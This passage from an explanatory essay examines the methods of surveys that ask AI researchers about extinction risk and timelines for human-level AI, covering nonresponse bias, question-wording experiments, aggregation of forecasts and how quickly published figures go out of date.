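3. The part in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*, which measures how far they go up and down together. A covariance always equals the correlation multiplied by the spread (standard deviation) of each variable.
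4. Because *R* is always 0 or 1, its spread is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this by *f* gives √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

The result is:

error = correlation between answering and opinion × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × spread of opinion

This is true of any set of answers, whatever people's reasons for responding. In the example with *k* = 1.5, the survey reports 40% when the truth is 31%, an error of about 0.092. With *f* = 0.15, the middle term is 2.38, and the spread of opinion is 0.46. The correlation is therefore 0.092 / (2.38 × 0.46), or about 0.08. This is very weak, since a correlation of 1 would mean that opinion completely determined who answered.

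If everyone in a random sample of *n* people answers, the typical error is the spread divided by √*n*. Setting 0.46/√*n* equal to 0.092 gives *n* = 25. So if *k* is 1.5, ESPAI's thousands of answers estimate the share of concerned authors about as well as a random sample of 25 authors who all answered. This figure applies only to this share. The same answers could match a far larger random sample on a question where opinion was unrelated to who took part.

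*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared survey estimates of how many US adults had received a Covid-19 vaccine with official vaccination records. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14. An Axios–Ipsos panel with about 1,000 responses a week was much more accurate.

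The Facebook survey reached only about 0.1% of American adults each week, which makes the middle term of Meng's identity about 32. A correlation of roughly 0.01 was enough to produce the 17-point error. Bradley and colleagues calculated that 250,000 responses could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10, which they could do because health authorities had counted the vaccinations. Nobody has counted how many AI researchers are concerned, so an error of the same size in ESPAI could go unnoticed.

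### What the checks on ESPAI can detect

Grace and colleagues looked for signs of nonresponse bias by searching public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They found several differences in who answered:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
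- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

These gaps matter only where the groups hold different views, and the groups mostly agree. Among respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Even if half of all authors were that senior, correcting their underrepresentation would move the total by only about 0.3 percentage points. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but only about one author in ten was a woman. AI Impacts points out that correcting for region would make the results more worrying, because respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median extinction probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those with one from Europe or North America.

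The comparison is good evidence that ESPAI isn't badly distorted by seniority, sector, gender or region. But it can't detect differences in opinion between people who match on those characteristics. Of two junior academics in Germany with similar publication records, one may think extinction is a real danger and answer the survey, while the other ignores any email about the future of AI. A team could partly test for this using public signs of opinion, for example by checking whether authors who had signed a statement about AI risk or written papers on AI safety were more likely to respond than their colleagues.

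The team also asked respondents how interested they were in the subject, and 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of these people were concerned and took part only because of their interest, removing them would lower the 40% in the running example to 33%, so AI safety enthusiasts alone can't account for most of the concern. AI Impacts' strongest evidence remains the 5% median among respondents who had thought little about the topic. But someone who has never thought much about AI risk may have a gut feeling that it is nonsense, and that feeling may decide whether they answer.

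People can also leave after seeing the questions. In 2023, 492 people, about 15% of those who opened ESPAI, answered nothing. AI Impacts notes that they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Even if all 492 left because they found the survey alarmist, counting them as unconcerned would lower the 40% only to 34%.

Among those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. AI Impacts argues that if the topic had deterred many people from starting, more would have quit when they reached the extinction questions. The low dropout rate is some evidence that it didn't, but people who have already spent ten minutes on a paid questionnaire have a good reason to finish it, whatever they think of the questions. Only 73% finished in 2022, so that year's results deserve somewhat less confidence.

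### Asking the people who did not answer

The most direct check is to go back and ask the non-respondents. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried this after surveying four groups in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people they surveyed, 170 responded (31%), and they worried that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely or a confused idea had ignored them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at a conference Müller had organised, supported this concern when he told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Like Thomas Dietterich a decade later, he did not take part because he objected to the questions.

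Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from that conference and 17 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, two of them from the most-cited list. Those two expected human-level AI earlier than was typical for their group. The third, from the conference, gave a date for a 50% chance of human-level AI that was later than the conference group's median but earlier than its mean.

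Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but they warned that the sample was too small for confidence. The warning should count for more than the finding, because the other 25 people did not respond even under personal pressure, and any who shared Dreyfus's view were probably among them. People who respond after a polite email may well have more in common with the original respondents than with those who still refuse.

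In 2024, ESPAI's invitation included a link where people could quickly explain why they didn't want to take part. According to AI Impacts, only 12 of the tens of thousands invited did so. Two of the 12 cited the survey's likely effects, such as advocacy for slowing AI down or attention going to long-term risks instead of systemic problems. AI Impacts suggests that about 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions. If they were all unconcerned and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 40% would fall to about 37%. That correction is small, but it is based on 12 people who were unusually willing to explain. AI Impacts also acknowledges that opinions may influence people who say they have no time, because someone more worried about AI might have found the time.

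### How large a difference is plausible

In an online discussion of the 2023 results, one critic argued that a 15% response rate was too low to reveal much about AI researchers in general. The critic said that many researchers aren't concerned about AI risk and so may never have opened the survey. The critic also relied on a computer science professor's impression that the results overstated colleagues' concern.

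One defender of the survey estimated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely as others to answer, the true share would be about 20% instead of 40% (the formula gives 18%). The defender found a threefold difference implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Even a twofold difference would have surprised the defender, since people's decisions to answer surveys have many causes, which can't all have large effects. The biggest demographic differences in ESPAI were around 1.5-fold, so the defender thought the true share might be 30% or 50%.

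The defender has the stronger argument about *k* = 3, which would require a correlation of 0.24 between opinion and answering, a strong link for an invitation that didn't mention risk. The professor's impression also has a selection problem, since people choose their friends and colleagues, and not everyone discusses extinction at work. But the demographic differences don't set an upper limit on *k*, because someone's view of AI risk could easily affect their interest in a survey about AI's future more than their gender or citation count does. Some authors also knew of ESPAI from press coverage or had taken it before. *k* = 1.5 requires a correlation of only 0.08, which is too weak for anyone to rule out by intuition.

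A range for *k* from about 0.67 to 2 seems reasonable for ESPAI, and it puts the true share between 25% and 50%. That range is a judgement, and a reader who disagrees can put other values into the formula. It is often easier to ask what value of *k* would change a decision. If a government would act differently only if fewer than 10% of researchers were concerned, *k* would have to be above 6, so the government can safely ignore nonresponse. If it wanted to know whether a majority were concerned, it would need better data, because a *k* slightly below 0.67 would change the answer.

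The defender also argued, sensibly, that bias distorts comparisons between years less than it distorts each year's figure. If the same kinds of people are overrepresented every year, a change between years can be real even when both figures are too high. This holds only if *k* stays about the same, and a year of headlines about AI danger might change who wants to answer.

### What survey teams can do

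The easiest remedy is an invitation that gives people little reason to base their decision to respond on their views about AI. Grace and colleagues described the topic as "the future of AI progress". The letter that Müller and Bostrom sent to highly cited authors said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which showed recipients roughly what one of the organisers believed. Even a neutral invitation reveals something about the survey, though. ESPAI's emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and saw no systematic effect on response rates, but it says this was not a careful experiment. Even equal response rates wouldn't show that the same kinds of people had responded to each logo.

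Payment helps by attracting people who care more about the money than the topic. In 2023, Grace's team offered $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. But the money probably appeals less to well-paid company staff, which may be one reason so few of them answered. Paying more may not solve this. When the critic in the online discussion suggested $100, a member of the survey team replied that they had tried it the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had responded. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to estimate the effect on the answers. This would be a good test, because if the extra people the money attracted were less concerned than the rest, the ordinary sample would probably be overstating concern.

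Weighting gives more influence to respondents from groups that answered less often. It can change the result a lot when groups disagree, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence had a 65% response rate and gave an average 24% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. Members of the Greek AI association had a 10% response rate and gave an average of 6%. The published average across all respondents was 18%, but weighting the four groups by the number of people invited would reduce it to about 12%.

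That correction assumes that the 26 Greek members who answered think like the 224 who didn't. Weighting can't fix differences within a group, so it would do little for ESPAI, where the groups the team compared mostly had similar views. The two large vaccine surveys also had large errors after weighting, because vaccinated people were more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same age and sex.

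The best remedy is to follow up a random subsample of non-respondents intensively. ESPAI had about 15,700 non-respondents in 2023. Suppose the team had picked 300 at random, phoned them and offered $500 each, and 180 had answered, of whom 45, or 25%, were concerned. Weighting this 25% and the original respondents' 40% by each group's share of the sample gives 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 25%, or about 27%. Even with no assumptions about the 120 people who still refused, the true share would lie between 19% and 53%, apart from chance error, compared with between 6% and 91% without the follow-up. The payments would come to $90,000, slightly less than the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts says it spent on rewards.

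The subsample has to be random, and the team has to pursue the difficult cases as hard as the easy ones. *Science and survey management* describes a large American family survey that, in its final phase, favoured areas with many unfinished cases and people who seemed more likely to respond. That tends to produce more interviews for the money, but it could miss the people whose absence causes the bias. Reluctant respondents may also answer carelessly. Olson, Feng and Witt (2008), in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?*, noted that researchers had worried about this for at least four decades without settling the question. An AI survey could limit this risk by asking the 300 people only two or three questions, including the one about catastrophe.

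## Wording the question

Even if everyone answered a survey, the results would depend on the wording of its questions. To measure this effect, a team can write two versions of a question and randomly choose which one each respondent sees. The two groups should hold much the same views, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. Grace and colleagues built several such experiments into ESPAI.

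Some changes in wording make little difference. In 2023 the survey asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave four examples. Half the respondents also saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems, which might have increased support among people who care more about discrimination than about losing control of AI. The two groups gave much the same answers. Other changes that look just as minor shifted forecasts by decades.

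### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI asked one group of respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls HLMI. It asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. It told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, regardless of adoption. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

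These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to compare the two dates.

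Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. One possibility is a pure framing effect, in which "tasks" and "occupations" bring different things to mind although they describe the same event. Another is that respondents think a job involves more than its tasks, since someone has to notice what needs doing and take responsibility for it. (Those are arguably tasks too.)

The questions also differed in what came before them. The occupations group first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a job brings specific obstacles to mind, which the phrase "every task" may not do.

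Finally, only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption can't explain much of the gap. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies perhaps 30% by 2037. They gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. Fear of disruption could account for that difference only if respondents thought there was about a two-in-three chance of a disaster halting science within 14 years.

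Researchers could separate the other explanations by asking some respondents about tasks after the questions on specific jobs, and asking others about occupations without those questions. Until someone does this, anyone who quotes one of the two dates should also quote the other.

Some evidence suggests that the earlier date is closer to what respondents expect. The survey also asked them how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At that pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation, although progress in one area of AI is narrower than the automation of every job.

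### Asking for a year or for a probability

A forecast of when something will happen can be drawn as a curve of probability rising over time, and a survey can ask for points on that curve in two ways. ESPAI asked half its respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

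The people who supplied years forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while those who supplied probabilities forecast a 50% chance within 34 years. The first group's forecast therefore implies that HLMI is more likely than not within 20 years, a period in which the second group gave it a less than even chance.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first ESPAI, found that the choice of format affected the answers to every forecasting question, an effect also seen in pilot studies. The survey has used the two formats together ever since, so the 2047 date combines results from both. One format alone would have given about 2040, and the other about 2057.

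The numbers in the questions may act as hints. Asking about the next 50 years suggests the milestone could take that long. Asking when the milestone will be 90% likely suggests it will happen eventually, and a sceptic has to write in a very large number to disagree. Neither format is clearly right.

Surveys that used different question formats can seem to show a change in opinion where there was none. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that other surveys around that time had asked only for years, the format that gives earlier dates, so their results are not directly comparable with ESPAI's blended date. The change in ESPAI's own forecast, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, is stronger evidence of a shift because both surveys used both formats. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

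### Four versions of the extinction question

Nearly every respondent in 2023 got two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. The first was the same for everyone, and the second was one of three versions chosen at random.

| What ESPAI asked for | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that HLMI's long-run effect is extremely bad, with human extinction as the example, assuming HLMI is built | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
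| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The chance that humans' inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the answers, as it should. But in the last version, the median for extinction caused by losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI in general. This seems to break a rule of probability, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause may have made extinction seem more likely by making it easier to imagine.

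The difference in answers is smaller than the gap between the medians makes it look. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. The median is therefore 5% when 47% of respondents give at least 10%, but 10% when 51% do. A difference of four percentage points in that share was enough to double the median, and with this many answers, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly five points. A headline saying that researchers see a 10% risk of losing control and a 5% risk from AI overall would be accurate about the medians but badly misleading.

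### Does the survey presuppose doom?

Thomas Dietterich read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He argued in Scientific American that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. He also objected that some questions tell people to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

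The second charge describes a real danger. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does. Their overall estimate of extinction from HLMI is 2%, but someone reporting it carelessly would give 10%. But only the first question in the table assumes that HLMI will exist, and it produced the lowest share of people giving at least 10%. The 5% median therefore doesn't depend on that assumption.

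The first charge is harder to test. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She didn't want this question to crowd out every other, but thought at least one survey should include it. That is a good reason to ask about extinction, though it doesn't show that ESPAI's questions are neutral. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. If mentioning extinction pushes answers up, the two halves should differ on the questions that followed, so the team could check Dietterich's charge by comparing them.

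Another critic, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the survey doesn't include an explanation of how AI would cause extinction. His complaint is fair, since an estimate is hard to use without knowing which scenario it refers to. But a more specific question may not produce lower estimates. The version that named loss of control came closest to giving a mechanism, and its answers were, if anything, higher.

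Dietterich's criticism seems strongest for the questions that begin with an argument. In one of them, respondents read an argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI does nearly all research, then judge how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance". When ESPAI asked directly for the chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years of HLMI, the median was 20%. The shorter period explains some of the difference, but people may also tend to agree with an argument they have just read when no counterargument follows.

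Another question in the survey leans the other way. When asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A journalist could therefore write that most AI researchers blame fear of AI on misunderstanding. That would be as accurate as the headlines about a 5% chance of extinction, which came from the same survey.

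### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest recorded wording effect in this area was among people who don't work in AI. In July 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a report on a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) forecast risks to humanity. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

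The graduates' median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% from AI. The institute then asked the same group again in a different format. It listed ten probabilities for comparison, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president, and asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

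There is little reason to treat either answer as what these people believed all along. Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, described a follow-up in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the team removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one remaining. They may have wanted only to say "very unlikely". Asking for percentages could have the same effect, since someone who wants to say "unlikely" may write 5% without having considered 0.005%. Karger recalled that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI causes extinction, she said she was an optimist and then said maybe 15%.

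The experiment changed both the format and the list of examples, and it always used the percentage format first. The format may matter by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 review, reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", so someone with a fixed level of worry might give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. That effect could hardly explain a 750,000-fold difference, so the examples probably account for most of it. Testing this would take four groups, with each format appearing both with and without the examples.

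Comparisons can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but researchers can run the same test on many risks with known frequencies to find which format gives the most accurate answers.

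AI Impacts gives several reasons for doubting that ESPAI's 5% really means a much smaller probability. One is that a person whose true estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1% rather than 5%. But the graduates had also answered 5% before they moved to 1 in 15 million, which makes this argument less convincing. A better argument is that ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than the others'. If 5% were only a careless way of saying "almost impossible", those respondents should have given lower numbers.

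At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect among them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still turn 5% into about 1 in 15,000. ESPAI could test this by giving the format to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents. Until then, the 5% is good evidence that researchers don't dismiss the risk when asked for a percentage, but much weaker evidence for the number itself.

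### Asking what worries people most

In the UCL survey, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three, and put 3.4% under existential risk.

That result measures salience (what comes to mind first), not probability. Suppose 1,000 researchers all give extinction a 5% chance, and 34 of them (3.4%) name it as their main worry. If all 1,000 gave it a 0.01% chance instead, 34 could still name it. The UCL result therefore can't refute or confirm ESPAI's median. If the median researcher gave extinction a 50% chance, though, it would be odd for so few to mention it.

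The same caution applies to another UCL finding, that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. ESPAI shows that many people hold this kind of view alongside serious concern about extinction. In 2023, 68% of its respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

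The 3.4% also depends on how the team drew its categories. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control (keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control), 2.0% concerned very advanced AI, and 1.0% concerned humans losing their agency or sense of meaning. Together with the 3.4%, these come to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, the largest category at 10.6%. The share of people would be somewhat lower, because some answers probably fell into more than one category. Someone who worries about uncontrolled AI may not be thinking of extinction, so the 10.4% could overstate concern about extinction. But ESPAI's extinction question also covers severe disempowerment, so the 3.4% is a poor match for it.

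Merging categories would make other worries look larger too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use. With either count, researchers were more likely to name what people do with AI than what AI might do on its own.

The UCL team had good reasons to ask an open question. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of extinction presupposes which risk matters and keeps people from describing the problem differently. With an open question, researchers can raise things a survey team might not have listed, such as hype (5.1%) or the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%). Rethink Priorities points out that respondents also can't pick a risk they had never considered until they saw it in a list. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation that the answers are valuable for what they reveal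 about researchers' current perceptions, and that the team was not using them as predictions.

The open question works better than ESPAI's for a research funder that wants to know which problems researchers would raise unprompted. The same people could answer both questions, as long as the open one came first, so that the mention of extinction couldn't influence what they wrote. Comparing their answers would show what probability of extinction people give when their main worry is misinformation or jobs, which neither survey can show on its own.

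### When the report changes the question

A team can ask a reasonable question and then describe it wrongly. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts that it started in June 2025. The survey described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", but the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

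Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and still give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. The table shows three experts with very different views who would all answer 23% if each gave the average share they expect.

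| Expert's chance that "rapid" will be the best match | Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 20% | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

For example, the first expert's answer is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. The vote share and the probability would be equal if everyone expected the panel to be unanimous, but then an expert who thought rapid progress unlikely might as reasonably answer 0%.

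The institute asked about the panel's future verdict because no official record will show whether progress was slow or rapid, which leaves nothing to check a direct forecast against. In 2030 it can compare the answers with the panel's actual verdict and reward accurate forecasters. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the report, defended presenting the results as probabilities on these grounds, but agreed that the text should have said "best matching". By early December 2025 the institute had gone further and rewritten the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in detail in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, and the institute deserves credit for correcting it within weeks.

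Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected almost no progress had no matching scenario and might conclude from the label that their view was extreme. Murphy replied that the words "best matching" let the slow scenario cover anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. This reply defends the logic of the question but doesn't show that the labels had no influence. The institute could test this by giving part of the panel a set of scenarios that starts with little or no progress.

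### Drafting a question

A question about catastrophe should define the outcome and give a date. In one survey of language technology researchers that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But one person may call a 1% chance plausible while another would require 30%. A clearer question would ask for the probability that AI causes the deaths of at least 90% of humanity before 2100. Permanent loss of human control needs its own question, to avoid the ambiguity in ESPAI's version.

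Precise definitions take respondents longer to read. According to 80,000 Hours, Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, and its description of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was three pages long. People who have agreed to spend hours on a forecasting tournament may read that much, but conference authors with 16 minutes for a whole survey won't. A short survey has room for a definition of two or three sentences, with an example of something that counts and something that doesn't.

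Survey teams should randomly assign respondents to the wordings they are unsure about, and the versions should differ in only one way. ESPAI's questions about tasks and occupations differed in several ways, so the survey can't show which difference changed the answers. Teams also need enough respondents. With 250 answers to each version, chance alone can produce a gap of about nine percentage points between two groups that hold the same views, and with 1,000 the gap can still be about four. A survey of 500 people can therefore test one important choice of wording, but probably not five.

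The team should publish the exact wording, along with the answer options and whatever came before the question. Bouchard could find the LEAP error because the institute's report printed the question in full. A paraphrase can drop words that matter. In its article for general readers, the UCL team gives its question as "What worries you most about AI?", which omits the words "one thing". Those words limited respondents to a single worry, so a reader needs them to understand why 3.4% is so low.

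Finally, the team should test whether people understand the question. AI Impacts does this before each survey by having test respondents talk through how they interpret the questions. A comprehension question in the survey itself can catch problems that a few test respondents miss. For example, after defining HLMI, a survey could ask whether HLMI would have arrived if machines could do every job better and more cheaply but the law still required human doctors. The right answer is yes, because the definition concerns what is feasible. LEAP could have asked what number someone should enter if they are 90% sure that a third of the panel will choose "rapid". If many experts had entered 90, the institute would have known before publishing that they had misunderstood the question.

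## Turning answers into a headline figure and keeping it current

The survey team has to reduce thousands of answers to a headline figure. For ESPAI's main extinction question, the team could accurately have reported either 5% or 16%.

### Why the mean is three times the median

A minority of high answers pulls the mean far above the median. For example, these ten invented answers have the same median (5%) and mean (16.2%) as ESPAI's: 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. The two highest answers account for 120 of the 162 percentage points, and without them the mean would be about 5%.

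The choice between the median and the mean depends on what the figure is for. The median is the better guide to what a researcher in the middle of the field thinks. But a minister who trusts all ten people equally and has no idea which of them is right has good reason to act on the mean, 16.2%, because it gives each person's estimate a one-in-ten weight. One careless answer can move the mean a long way, though. If the person who gave 80% had meant to type 8%, the correct mean would be 9%.

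Forecasting researchers sometimes use the geometric mean instead, which is found by multiplying the n answers together and taking the nth root. This reduces the influence of very high answers, but a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, no matter what everyone else answered.

### From three answers to one date

Forecasts of when something will happen take more work. Each ESPAI respondent gave three year-probability pairs, which Grace and colleagues combined in three steps.

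1. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that rise from 0% towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that control the timing and the steepness. The curve supplies a probability for every year, including years the person never mentioned.
2. For each year, they took the mean of everyone's probabilities.
3. They found the year in which this mean reached 50%.

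With three invented respondents, the result looks like this:

| Chance of HLMI | By 2033 | By 2043 | By 2053 | By 2073 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 50% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| Respondent B | 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Respondent C | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Mean | 24% | 48% | 61% | 73% |

The mean reaches 50% in about 2044. If C's curve reaches 50% in 2123, averaging the three people's own 50% dates (2033, 2043 and 2123) would instead give 2066.

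In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean far more than early answers could lower it. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% date and 28, about one in six, did so for the 90% date. The published median of 2075 for a 90% chance is therefore probably earlier than it would be if they had counted everyone who answered.

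A related limitation is that ESPAI's gamma curves always approach 100%, so they can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never match people at everything.

The choice of curve matters most when people give low probabilities. If someone gives HLMI a 4% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 50, a gamma curve through the last two answers reaches 50% after about 84 years. A Weibull curve reaches it after 82 years and a log-normal curve after 94. All three curves come within a percentage point of the person's first answer, so we can't tell from the answers which is right.

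The choice of curve hardly affects the HLMI date. ESPAI's combined forecast reached 50% after 24 years, and at that point all three curves give this person a probability of about 13%. The date for full automation of labour is less secure. It was 93 years away, but the survey usually asked about periods of 50 years at most, so the date depends heavily on how the curves are extended beyond the answers people gave.

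Adamczewski took up these choices in the 2024 reanalysis. AI Impacts released new charts and the code for them that December, so anyone who prefers a different curve or average can now try it on the real data. The examples so far give a sense of which choices are worth checking first:

| Choice | Where the example comes from | Gap between the resulting dates |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, Weibull or log-normal curve | The invented respondent above | 12 years |
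| Asking for years or for probabilities | HLMI in ESPAI 2023 | 17 years |
| Median or mean of people's dates | Müller and Bostrom, 50% date | 41 years |
| Asking about tasks or occupations | ESPAI 2023 | 69 years |

The largest gap between dates comes from whether the question asks about tasks or occupations, and no choice of curve fitted to the answers can remove it. An analyst can average the two dates, but neither group of respondents gave the date that results.

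### What a single date leaves out

ESPAI's combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. The same figure would result if every respondent gave 10%, or if one in ten were certain and the rest thought it impossible. A government would probably want to respond differently to the second case, because it would need to find out why those respondents were certain.

The real answers fall somewhere between these extremes. Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual forecasts alongside the combined curve, and the forecasts spread widely across the chart. The combined curve's 95% confidence interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. The team attributes this to the larger sample, which made the average more certain, and warns that the individual predictions had not converged.

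Anyone reporting an average forecast can show how much researchers disagree by giving the range that contains the middle half of the individual answers. The confidence interval around the average is useful for judging whether the average has changed since the last survey, but it doesn't show how widely the answers vary.

### How quickly the answers age

The HLMI date moved from 2060 in ESPAI 2022 to 2047 in the 2023 survey, so a journalist who quoted the older date at the end of 2023 would have been 13 years out. Old figures can't be corrected by a standard amount, because the date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. The date for full automation moved later and then earlier, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

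Forecasts of narrower achievements changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, and their 50% dates moved one year earlier on average, though eleven moved later. This must be partly because respondents in 2023 expected most of the tasks within ten years, and nearby dates have less room to move. Even so, a big change in the HLMI date is poor evidence that researchers have changed their minds about the next few years.

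Müller and Bostrom mention a tendency for predictions of human-level AI to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when they are made. ESPAI's respondents didn't follow this pattern. They put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so only the 2023 figure is close to 25. A writer who repeats that figure in December 2026, saying that researchers expect HLMI "in 24 years", mistakenly moves their forecast from 2047 to 2050.

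Old survey answers often reappear in newer publications. In September 2026, Fortune published Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), which used the extinction medians from ESPAI 2022 as evidence of current fears. Academic publishing adds further delays, as the table shows.

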